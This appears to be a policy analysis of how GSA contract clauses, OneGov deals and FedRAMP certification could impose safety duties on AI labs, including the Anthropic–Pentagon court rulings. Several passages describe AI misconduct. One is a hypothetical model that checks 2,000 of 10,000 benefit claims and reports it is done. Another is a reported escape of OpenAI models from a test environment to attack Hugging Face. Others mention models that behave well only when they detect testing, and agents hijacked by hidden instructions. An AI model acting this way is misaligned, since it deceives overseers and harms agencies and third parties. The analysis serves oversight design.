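OpenAI's stronger protection may be its technical controls. It says it will run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its monitoring and safety filters, and involve its own security-cleared staff. The deal may not settle who has the final say if those filters block something the Pentagon considers lawful. Altman told staff he hoped the government would put up with the filters to get the best models. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

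That competition makes it hard for any lab to maintain a position alone, but it helps a buyer that wants to impose safety duties. GSA can offer every lab the same term at once, so that none of them loses business to a less careful rival by accepting it. Anthropic may be receptive, since in Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company will let evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but wants more burdensome commitments to apply across the industry.

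### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. It sued in federal court in San Francisco over the designation under section 3252 of title 10, a defence purchasing law, and over the orders by Trump and Hegseth. It challenged the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in the D.C. Circuit, because Congress gave that court exclusive jurisdiction over such cases.

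On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued the preliminary injunction that led GSA to restore Anthropic to the schedule. She ruled for the company again on 27 August, finding that the administration had punished it for protected speech. That ruling permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures before her, as CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Lin noted in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions she was reviewing.

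The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it heard the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war, the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

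On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The absence of a kill switch did not reassure the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever.

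The majority also rejected the free-speech argument that had succeeded before Lin. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering deliberate subversion, because the statute uses it alongside words such as "sabotage". She did not think Congress meant the law to reach a contractor that openly enforced restrictions on its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

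On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse thinks it will probably rehear this one too (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so.

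GSA could sign a new deal with Anthropic on 27 October because the courts had split. Lin had blocked Trump's government-wide ban, while the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld applied only to the Pentagon's own supply chain. Civilian agencies were free to buy Claude, and many wanted to. Wilkinson wrote that Anthropic's relationship with officials outside the Pentagon appeared solid.

GSA can enforce a safety duty without a supply-chain designation by declining to buy from a lab that refuses to let CAISI test its model. If the lab claimed retaliation, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning on speech would help GSA. GSA's position would be much weaker if it also tried to stop other companies from dealing with the lab, as Hegseth did.

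The ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, as Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests. If labs come to fear exclusion, they may hesitate to report incidents to a government that could use the reports against them. Anyone drafting a reporting duty will have to account for this.

### The case against "regulation by contract"

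Tillipman uses the dispute to argue against what she calls "regulation by contract". She is writing about military AI and is mainly concerned with limiting what the government does with it, but several of her premises are also relevant to safety duties for the labs.

She starts by observing that the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals between the government and individual vendors. Such a deal binds only the parties that sign it, and the public has no say in its terms. Her main example is OpenAI's surveillance amendment, which Altman announced on social media. GSA's framework contracts give the public more of a say, since GSA publishes its standard clauses and asked for comments on the AI clause. But a clause can't bind a lab that decides not to sell to the government.

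Tillipman also argues that what the parties can enforce depends on the type of contract and on who holds it. Other transaction agreements have no default procedure for disputes. If a model reaches the military through a company such as Palantir, the important terms may be in a private contract between that company and the lab. Orders from GSA's schedule come with the FAR's default rules, but sales through Carahsoft raise the same problem of private terms.

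Tillipman's point about enforcement is her strongest, at least for military AI. If the Pentagon used ChatGPT in a way that OpenAI believed the contract prohibited, OpenAI would ordinarily have to keep providing the service and seek money afterwards. It might be able to terminate the contract, but only after the misuse had happened. Tillipman concludes that only the lab's technical controls could prevent the misuse, and the Pentagon treats such controls as obstacles in its strategy.

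Under a safety duty, the lab makes a promise and the government enforces it. The government can use the same powers that make it hard to hold to its own promises as a customer. GSA can stop ordering a product, decline to renew, or remove the product from the schedule, and it showed in February that it can remove one within a day. An agency whose staff rely on a product may not want GSA to remove it over a late incident report, so a workable duty also needs milder penalties.

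Tillipman also argues that the administration is removing standard purchasing rules while relying more on negotiated terms. Officials can then rewrite or drop those terms when they become inconvenient. She wants Congress and the courts to settle questions about surveillance and lethal targeting.

The best reply is that contracts are quick, enforceable and already in place. GSA's AI clause took effect about seven months after its first draft, while Congress has not yet passed a general statute on frontier AI. Someone who agrees with Tillipman that Congress should decide when the military may use autonomous weapons can still want GSA to require a model test in the meantime.

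This reply does not solve the durability problem. GSA's first draft also contained an "any lawful" use requirement much like Hegseth's, so the same quick process can produce terms that weaken a lab's safeguards. If a lab accepts a testing duty from one administration, the next may demand that it remove the restrictions being tested.

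## Putting a safety term into existing contracts and passing it down to the lab

GSA can put its AI clause into new contracts by telling its contracting officers to use it. Adding it to existing contracts takes longer. Binding a lab to it is harder still, because the company that accepts a new schedule term is often a reseller.

The clause mainly protects government data. It also has short terms on testing, reporting violations and model changes, so anyone who wants stronger safety duties would probably start by amending it.

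### Three versions of the clause

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The law firm alert Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) described the dispute with Anthropic as background to the draft, and one of the proposed terms came close to what Anthropic had refused. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*, that term would have barred contractors from refusing to produce an output or perform an analysis because of their own discretionary policies. If an agency had asked Claude for something that Anthropic's usage policy forbids, the policy would not have justified a refusal.

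A lab's usage policy is one of its main protections against dangerous requests, so this term would have made the government's AI less safe in at least some cases. GSA dropped the term in the June draft, which Wiley described in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

The table compares the March draft (GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026) with the June draft and the final text in GSA's memo RGO-2026-01. Two more law firm alerts cover the June changes to remedies: Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

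| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which a large language model processes government data, except where its role is incidental or it is part of a common commercial product | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data |
| Licence and ownership | Licence for any lawful government purpose | Narrower licence; contractors keep their intellectual property | Broader definition of the background material that belongs to the contractor |
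| Foreign components | "American AI Systems" only | Screening based on the risk from foreign ownership | Foreign-control terms remain, but contractors need not pass them down for fully open models or open-source components |
| Who is bound | The contractor, which answers for its service providers | The contractor, which must also get attestations from the model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider | The contractor, and subcontractors that handle government data |
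| Remedies | Suspension, termination and uncapped decommissioning costs | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem; written notice and a chance to put things right before termination; a cap on decommissioning costs, set by the contracting officer | Suspension at any time; decommissioning costs capped at 25% of the order |

The changes from the June draft to the final text mostly favour contractors, but they broadened the government's power to suspend a model. The draft let an agency suspend a model only "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", and the final text has no such limit.

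### What the comments changed

GSA took the first round of comments informally, through the schedule programme's web page and mailbox, until 3 April. It told companies that it would consider their views but not formally respond to them (GSA, 2026). It published the June draft in the Federal Register, held a listening session in July and accepted comments until 3 August.

By then the contractors had won several changes. PSC, a council of companies that sell services to the government, welcomed the narrower licence and the new approach to foreign ownership but still wanted a phased timetable and clearer limits on scope (PSC, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed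 industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

The most important disagreement for AI safety was about who should have the duties. The June draft assigned them by role to developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply chain. Letson and colleagues warned that some of these companies might not be party to the main contract. PSC called this approach unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A contractor that downloads such a model may have no dealings with its developer, who may not know that the government is using it.

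The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents makers of business software, wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers of language models. Nvidia's external affairs chief wrote, in a comment that Will quotes, that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA came closer to Nvidia's position.

Nvidia's principle makes sense for a clause about data, since a company that never receives an agency's records can't leak them. It works badly for a safety duty, because the company that trained a model knows most about its dangerous abilities and past failures, even if it never sees a government document.

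Civil-society groups focused on political bias. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and both drafts included those principles as contract terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups objected in a joint letter. The final text instead calls for contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and acknowledge uncertainty.

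The groups were only partly satisfied. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the government can still ask for documents about a contractor's compliance with the principles and assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors over particular views. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text still left some room for "political weaponization", but less than before.

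Anyone drafting a safety test could make the same mistake by writing a contract that lets the government suspend a model for being "unsafe" without defining the word. One administration might then suspend a model that helps with cyberattacks, and the next might suspend one that declines to help with surveillance.

Tillipman had criticised several parts of GSA's approach, and the final text addressed two of her criticisms. The "Hallelujah" in the headline was her response to the removal of most of the bias language, which she considered unworkable "both technically and contractually". She had also wanted a clearer definition of the information that vendors must protect. At the July session she proposed asking whether a record is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer that by combining records that don't reveal it individually.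 The final definition of "government usage context" uses nearly the same tests. It would cover, for instance, a log showing that one office had suddenly begun asking Claude about a particular foreign port.

GSA did not resolve her wider objection to making AI policy by contract, since officials can still rewrite the clause without going to Congress.

### From memo to binding contract

GSA announced the final text on 28 September as a class deviation. From 19 October, contracting officers had to include it in new solicitations and contracts within its scope.

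Existing contracts did not change automatically. The general instructions in the April version of the memo (GSA, 2026) left contracting officers to decide whether open solicitations and awarded contracts needed updating, and Will reports the same discretion for the AI clause. An officer who wants to add the clause to an existing contract needs the vendor's agreement, because the standard terms for commercial purchases allow changes only in writing and with both parties' consent.

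GSA uses a two-part process to change the terms of schedule contracts, because asking thousands of vendors one at a time would take years. It issues a "refresh", a new version of the standing solicitation that companies answer when they apply to join the schedule, so new vendors sign up on the new terms. It also sends existing vendors a mass modification, a single amendment that makes the same changes to all their contracts. Inside Government Contracts (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, explains that this keeps terms consistent across contracts signed at different times.

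A modification needs the vendor's acceptance, but GSA can penalize vendors that don't accept. In GSA's *Administrative Notice for MAS Refresh 19 and Upcoming Mass Modification* (2023), companies had 90 days to accept, after which they could lose access to GSA's online sales systems or have their contracts cancelled. For the AI clause, the law firm Bradley (2026) expected a 60-day window. A vendor can't avoid the changes by ignoring a modification, because if it misses one before the next refresh, GSA includes the changes from both in the next amendment it sends.

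This gives GSA a lot of power over a reseller. Carahsoft sells many companies' products through the schedule, and refusing a modification because of a safety term for Claude would put all those sales at risk. Anthropic doesn't face that choice, and it could refuse to sign the matching term in its own agreement with Carahsoft after Carahsoft had accepted the modification. Carahsoft would then have to drop Claude or break its contract with GSA.

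The AI clause has had trouble getting through this process. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA first planned to include it in Refresh 31, then moved it to Refresh 32 and extended the comment period. Refresh 32 came out in June, while GSA was still taking comments on the second draft. Refresh 33 was late, and GSA's *Significant Changes Attachment for MAS Refresh 33* (2026) had listed other supply-chain terms for it. On 5 October, days after releasing Refresh 33, GSA previewed Refresh 34, according to Inside Government Contracts.

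GSA scheduled Refresh 34, which includes the AI clause, for 6 November. It is unclear whether the refresh went out then or has gone out since. If GSA sent the mass modification that day, a 60-day window would close on 5 January 2027 and a 90-day window on 4 February. Some vendors could therefore still be selling AI to agencies on the old terms more than three months after the clause took effect, unless their contracting officers had added the clause to their contracts individually.

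Another problem is that the modification might not cover orders agencies have already placed. According to the contracting consultancy iQuasar's *GSA MAS Refresh 32* (2026), most of the changes in Refresh 32 applied only to new orders, but one clause also applied to existing orders. GSA could apply a safety term to existing orders too. Otherwise, an agency with a year left on its ChatGPT order might have to wait until renewal or negotiate the change itself.

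The new OneGov deals run for 27 months, so GSA would do best to settle any safety duty before it signs one, while the lab still wants something from the agency.

### When the clause applies

The clause covers products such as chatbots, AI agents and document tools if a language model is a material feature and the product receives or produces government data. Otherwise it is "self-deleting", meaning it stays in the contract but has no effect. This is useful on the schedule, where one modification may go to furniture sellers as well as software sellers.

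According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause self-deletes when a contractor uses the model only in its internal systems. It also does so when the government does not need or access a product's AI features, or does not process its data with them. An agency that buys accounting software and never uses the built-in chatbot would gain little from a duty on the chatbot's maker.

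The exception for internal systems is riskier. Suppose a contractor uses Claude to write the code for a new benefits system and delivers only the finished software. The agency has not bought Claude and its staff never use it, so the clause would probably not apply unless the contracting officer had specifically identified the tool. But a fault in the model could put a security hole in the benefits system. An officer buying important software should ask which models the contractor will use to write it and, if necessary, name them in the contract.

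Where the clause applies, it takes precedence over commercial terms, including contractors' policies and the "click-wrap" and "browse-wrap" agreements that users accept by clicking a button or just using a website. A civil servant who clicks "I agree" when opening ChatGPT therefore does not give up the terms GSA negotiated.

A safety term would need a rule giving it precedence over the lab's terms of service. Suppose GSA won the right to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but the lab's terms prohibited users from trying to make the model do so. Without the rule, the lab could suspend the government's testers for breaking its terms.

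But the same rule can weaken a lab's own safeguards. It covers "contractor policies" as well as legal boilerplate, so a future clause requiring models to answer all lawful requests would override a usage policy that forbids some of them. The March draft would have done roughly that. Drafters of a safety duty could reduce this danger by stating that the lab may keep any safeguard the clause does not expressly prohibit.

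### Where a duty can get lost

A precedence rule determines which document controls when two conflict, but it does not make Anthropic a party to a contract between GSA and Carahsoft. Flowdown is meant to extend the clause to the lab. The contractor must put the clause into its agreements with subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model that processes government data as part of the product.

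The final text defines a subcontractor to include any supplier or vendor that provides something in connection with the contract and "processes, transmits, or handles" government data. Suppose GSA adds a duty to report serious faults in a model, and an agency orders Claude Enterprise from Carahsoft. Anthropic should count as a subcontractor because it runs the service and receives the agency's prompts. Carahsoft would have to obtain Anthropic's agreement to the duty, use its best efforts to vet the company, and keep documents showing it had done both.

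Now suppose the agency uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, which it buys from a reseller. Amazon runs the model on its own systems and says it does not share customers' prompts with the companies that developed the models. Amazon handles government data, but Anthropic might not, in which case the duty would stop at Amazon. Anthropic could then discover a dangerous fault in Claude without having to report it to the government, even though the agency was using the same model as in the first example.

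Under Perplexity's direct contract with GSA, whether the clause reaches a model's developer depends on who hosts the model. When Perplexity's research tool sends a question to a model hosted by OpenAI, OpenAI receives the data, so the clause should pass down to OpenAI. If Perplexity ran a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer would receive no data and the clause would not reach it.

Even when the clause reaches the lab, fault reports have to go back up the contract chain. Anthropic would report a fault to Carahsoft, which would tell the contracting officer, who might then have to find someone able to understand it. This is slow and may also discourage candour. Carahsoft has sold OpenAI's products alongside Anthropic's, and a lab might be reluctant to describe an unfixed security flaw to a company that also works with its rival.

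If Anthropic never reported the fault, the government would ordinarily have a contract claim only against Carahsoft, the reseller. Carahsoft could then try to enforce its private agreement with Anthropic, but it earns money by selling Claude and would be reluctant to do so. It could also say that it had checked Anthropic's written assurances and could not have discovered the fault. The clause makes the main contractor responsible for carrying it out but requires only best efforts in vetting subcontractors, so the government and Carahsoft could argue for a long time about whether Carahsoft was in breach.

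GSA could fix much of this by placing safety duties on the model's developer, as the June draft did, and leaving the data duties where they are. It could answer PSC's objection about open-weight models by limiting the safety duties to developers that are paid for the model's use. The duties would then cover Anthropic when an agency used Claude through Amazon, but not a university that had put a model online for free.

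GSA could also require the lab itself to accept the safety duties in writing as a condition of a OneGov deal, since GSA negotiates these deals with the product's maker even when agencies order from resellers. The lab should promise to report directly to GSA, and the reseller should receive only what it needs to manage the order. For models that agencies get through a cloud company outside OneGov, GSA could refuse to list the product until the lab signs a similar commitment.

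None of these changes would extend the duties to a company's conduct in general, such as Anthropic's work on an experimental model it had never sold.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to suspend use of the model. The government can do this "at any time", so an agency can have its staff stop using ChatGPT without first proving a breach. Suspension is also less drastic than removing a product from the schedule, which GSA did with Claude in February, because the contract remains in place and staff can resume using the model once the lab has fixed the problem.

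The government can go further and terminate an order for cause if the contractor breaks its terms. The contractor may then owe decommissioning costs, the reasonable expense of taking the system out of use. The March draft did not cap these costs. The June draft would have required each contracting officer to set a cap as a percentage of the contract's value, and the final text sets the cap at 25% of the affected order's value.

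A contractor could owe up to 25 percent of an order's value in decommissioning costs, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. But for some OneGov orders, the maximum is negligible. It would have been 25 cents under the old $1 offer for Claude, and it is about 12 cents at Google's current price of $0.47 per agency, however much it costs the agency to move its work elsewhere. If GSA wants decommissioning costs to deter anyone from breaking a safety duty, it needs to set a minimum amount or base the cap on the normal commercial price.

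The company that holds the contract also bears these costs first. When that company is Carahsoft, Anthropic pays only if the private agreement between them passes the costs on. Suspension affects the lab more directly under metered pricing, because the lab stops earning money as soon as the agency stops using the model. Under a flat fee, suspension may benefit the lab. If an agency that had paid Google $0.47 suspended Gemini, Google would keep the fee and save the cost of running the model.

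## What FedRAMP approval can and cannot require

A FedRAMP certification belongs to the company that runs a cloud service, so the certification's duties bind OpenAI directly even when an agency buys ChatGPT from Carahsoft. Those duties already include giving notice of changes and reporting incidents. A lab also has good reason to keep its certification, because GSA requires one for OneGov, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026).

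FedRAMP exists to protect government data. A lab could follow every FedRAMP rule while selling agencies a model that gives deceptive answers. It could also add a new model to its service and tell agencies two weeks later.

### How a service gets and keeps approval

Congress created the current version of FedRAMP in the FedRAMP Authorization Act at the end of 2022, replacing earlier guidance (FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*). The programme checks a cloud service once so every agency can reuse the results. In 2024 the White House budget office told the programme to work faster.

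Before using a certified service, each agency must still decide whether the risk is acceptable for its own purposes and issue an "authorization to operate". An agency that distrusts a certified model can therefore decline to use it. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the programme stopped calling its own approval an "authorization" because too many people thought that approval meant accepting the risk on behalf of the whole government.

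FedRAMP used to sort services into Low, Moderate and High impact levels, according to how much harm a breach could do. It now has four certification classes. Classes B, C and D roughly match the old levels, and Class A is a new entry level.

Companies can get certified in two ways. Under the older one, Rev5, a company usually finds an agency to sponsor it and documents how it meets controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. The newer one, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of that written explanation with measurable evidence on "Key Security Indicators". One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the company keeps reviewing whether its security training works, including for staff in high-risk roles.

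GSA announced 20x in March 2025, and FedRAMP opened it to all companies in the summer of 2026. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. One set of rules now covers both routes. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) says these rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, although some have grace periods.

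To stay certified, a company must keep looking for and fixing weaknesses, notify its customers of significant changes, and report certain incidents. FedRAMP calls this "ongoing certification". It used to be called "continuous monitoring", which most people had come to understand as running vulnerability scans. FedRAMP also tests companies' security inboxes every quarter (FedRAMP 2026, change log).

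### Where the labs stand

The three labs have taken different routes, and Anthropic relies partly on other companies' certifications. The table shows their status as of November 2026, except for the Claude entries, which come from Anthropic's own description in July.

| Service | FedRAMP status |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API Platform | 20x pilot, Class C (Moderate) |
| Gemini for Government | 20x pilot, Class B (Low) |
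| Claude for Government | High, according to Anthropic |
| Claude through Amazon's GovCloud or Google's Assured Workloads | High, through the cloud company |
| Anthropic's own 20x application | Not yet certified |

Perplexity was ahead of all three on 20x. It received the first Class C certification under the full rules rather than the pilot (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

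FedRAMP lists OpenAI's service as certified as of 9 January 2026, but OpenAI (2026) announced its Moderate approval on 27 April. The earlier date may refer to a Low certification. Google has a Low certification for Gemini for Government, but Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* also describes how agencies can set up the product to meet the High requirements.

Claude is the hardest case for a buyer. Anthropic told customers on its help page in July that Claude for Government had High authorisation and Claude Enterprise had none. GSA's current discount is for Claude Enterprise. Anthropic's own FedRAMP listing still showed no certification in November, so an agency should check which version it is ordering and whose certification covers it.

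FedRAMP has also had a priority route for AI since August 2025. To qualify, a chatbot service had to meet five criteria set out by FedRAMP (2025):

- business features such as single sign-on
- a guarantee to keep customers' data separate
- demand from at least five major agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- a place on GSA's schedule
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months

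As of June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise was the only service on the priority list.

None of the criteria concerns how the model behaves. FedRAMP could have added one that did, such as a completed CAISI test, and a lab that wanted to reach federal customers quickly would have had a reason to agree. Labs would have less reason to agree now that any company can apply for 20x. Still, nearly 100 products had begun the process by early November, so some labs might accept such a requirement in exchange for an earlier review.

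### Notice of significant changes

Companies used to need the government's permission before making a significant change to a certified service. In February 2026 FedRAMP began letting them give notice instead. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) calls the permission rule one of the biggest reasons companies had built separate versions of their products for the government.

The company decides which category a change falls into. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets these duties for Classes B, C and D:

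- **Routine recurring changes** include ordinary patches and extra computing capacity. The company does not have to give notice.
- **Adaptive changes** are larger but still a normal part of improving a service. The company must give notice within 10 business days *after* finishing.
- **Transformative changes** alter the service's risks or what customers must do to use it safely. The company must share its initial plans at least 30 business days before starting and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It must report again within five business days of finishing the work, and within five of verifying it.

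Moving to a different certification class requires a new assessment. In an emergency, a company can make any other change before sending the paperwork.

Notices go to "all necessary parties" through the company's certification records. During the trial of these rules, most companies also emailed their agency customers. A notice must explain the change, the reason for it, its effect on customers and why the company chose that category for the change. It must also include a copy of the business or security impact analysis.

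FedRAMP can ask for a company's records of how it classified its changes, which should discourage the most obvious misuse. But it can delay a change or require advance approval only under a corrective action plan or another agreement with the company.

### Incident reports

Federal law's definition of a security incident, which FedRAMP quoted in an April 2026 proposal, includes violations of a service's acceptable use policies as well as threats to information. But under FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*, a company must report an incident only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

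FedRAMP's older rule, *Incident Communication*, also covered lost availability and gave companies one hour to report any incident. Under the rule replacing it, companies no longer have to report an outage that neither exposes nor corrupts agency data.

The deadline for the first report depends on the service's class and on how badly the incident could affect agencies, which the company rates from 1 to 5. A company that does not give a rating must treat the incident as a 5.

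| Class | Rated 3 to 5 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 hours | 1 business day | 1 business day |
| C | 1 hour | 24 hours | 1 business day |
| D | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Class A companies have the same targets as Class B, but for them the first report is a recommendation.

The company emails FedRAMP, follows each affected agency's own reporting procedure and posts the report on a secure site. It then sends updates until it has resolved the incident, followed by a final report. These deadlines are strict, but they start to run only once the company has decided that the incident is reportable. The rules require it to decide "promptly" but do not give a number of hours.

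### Four test cases

The rules work well for an ordinary data leak. Suppose a fault in ChatGPT Enterprise exposes one agency's personnel records to another customer and seriously disrupts the agency's work. The leak affects the confidentiality of federal data, and OpenAI would probably rate it a 3. As a Class C company, it would have one hour to send its first report. Google, which has a Class B certification, would have six hours to report the same leak from Gemini for Government.

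A new hosting region is harder to classify. If Google moved a large volume of agency records to a data centre in another region, the change would probably count as transformative, and agencies would get six weeks' notice. If Google only added servers there to handle busy periods, it could call the change routine and not notify agencies. The distinction makes sense for security, because the concern is where agency records go.

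FedRAMP's notice rules are weakest when a lab replaces a model but keeps the same security controls. FedRAMP lists adding models to an approved AI service as an example of an adaptive change, provided that federal data is not exposed to new services. The lab can therefore notify agencies after they have started using the model.

This is roughly what the rules allowed with GPT-5.6. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July 2026 and made them available to federal customers a day later, under its existing certification. If this counted as an adaptive change, OpenAI would have had until 24 July to send a notice, by which time agency staff could have been using the models for two weeks.

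The notice must cover new security risks, but FedRAMP does not require the lab to say whether the new model is more likely to deceive its users or help with a cyberattack. A lab that retrains an existing model might not send a notice at all. It could argue that a model with the same name and slightly different behaviour belongs in the routine category, which includes "normal fixes and improvements" to code.

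The last case is a model that behaves deceptively. Suppose an agency asks ChatGPT to check 10,000 benefit claims for duplicates, and the model checks 2,000 of them and reports that it has finished. No data has leaked and no record has changed, so OpenAI would probably not have to tell FedRAMP, even if it knew what the model had done.

But if the model had marked the other 8,000 claims as checked in the agency's database, those false entries would have damaged the integrity of federal data, and OpenAI might have had to report them. OpenAI could argue that the agency had given the model permission to edit the database, and that the law's definition of an incident refers to data jeopardised "without lawful authority". FedRAMP could settle this by stating that false entries made by a certified AI service count as a loss of integrity.

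Even a clear rule on false entries would not cover deception elsewhere. If OpenAI's own tests showed that the model hid its mistakes, or a bank complained that the model had done so, the incident rule would not require OpenAI to tell the agencies using the same model.

### Why approval covers the service and not the model

FedRAMP certifies cloud services. Anthropic's help page says that AI models are "software components, not cloud services", and that a customer meets its security obligations through the platform that hosts the model. This description is fair, and it means that Claude could change a great deal without affecting the host platform's certification.

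Most FedRAMP controls are meant to keep outsiders out, limit what insiders can see, and make sure the company notices when something goes wrong. These controls matter for AI too, because someone who broke into a lab's service could read an agency's prompts or tamper with the model. But a model can be dangerous even when nobody has attacked it. For example, it can give an agency false answers, and encrypting the conversation does not prevent that.

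In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI models that included GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and carried out an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov/FCW reported that agencies got access to GPT-5.6 weeks after the attack. FedRAMP's rules did not require OpenAI to report the incident unless it put federal data at risk.

At a conference on 23 July, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said of companies that approached security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace". OpenAI's service still had its certification in November.

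### Adding AI controls

FedRAMP could add requirements written for AI. NIST adapts its SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to particular technologies through "overlays", which add controls, adjust existing ones or explain how to apply them. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for AI, with separate versions for generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Each 20x indicator lists the SP 800-53 controls it relates to, so FedRAMP could turn parts of an overlay into new indicators without redesigning the programme.

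Similar work gives an idea of what an overlay would cover. The *SAFE-AI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, matches NIST-based controls to known attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* applies the department's security process to an AI system from purchase to disposal.

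An overlay of this kind would be worth having. It could require a lab to protect its model weights from theft, test whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack an agent, record which model version handled each request, and log everything an agent does to an agency's files. In the benefits example, the agency could use that log to discover that the model had checked only 2,000 claims.

However, an overlay for securing AI mostly addresses attackers. It would not necessarily require a lab to test whether its model deceives people when no attacker is involved, or whether it would help a legitimate user make a pathogen. FedRAMP could write such a requirement itself, but a lab might object that the programme's statute concerns the security of cloud services. That objection would be weaker against a test for deception that corrupts agency records than against the pathogen test.

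FedRAMP would also have to decide who sets the standard. It recently removed most of the specific values in the Rev5 controls and now expects companies to choose their own. That may be sensible for password rules, but if FedRAMP did the same for AI, a lab could promise to test every new model for dangerous abilities and then decide for itself which results counted as dangerous.

### One approval for every agency

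The strongest argument for using FedRAMP is that a lab would have to prove something only once for every agency to be able to rely on it. A small agency with no AI specialists would get the same protection as the Department of Energy. FedRAMP can also enforce its rules without a contract dispute. For example, if a company fails to follow the incident rules, FedRAMP can give it three months to fix its procedures and revoke its certification if it does not.

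Reusing FedRAMP approval limits what more an agency can demand. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) forbids agencies to demand information from a certified service beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. A lab could cite this rule if GSA's contracts required it to share the results of its model tests. GSA could answer that the rule covers only security information, or its head could make the finding. It would be safer to make the finding before adding the requirement to hundreds of orders.

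The most serious objection to adding AI controls is that they could delay agencies' access to new models. FedRAMP dropped its permission rule because the rule discouraged companies from giving the government their ordinary products. If every new model needed approval, agencies could be left with an older one, which might be less safe as well as less capable. FedRAMP could avoid most of this delay by requiring evidence about a new model without making the lab wait for a decision.

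Duplication is easier to solve. A lab might face similar questions from FedRAMP, CAISI and GSA, whose AI clause sets its own reporting deadlines. The three could agree on one form and share the answers.

A harder problem is that FedRAMP's assessors may not be trained to evaluate AI models. Most are private security firms, though Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* names FedRAMP itself as the assessor for Gemini for Government. Someone who is good at checking access controls may not know how to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested. An untrained assessor could check only that the lab had written a document about deception.

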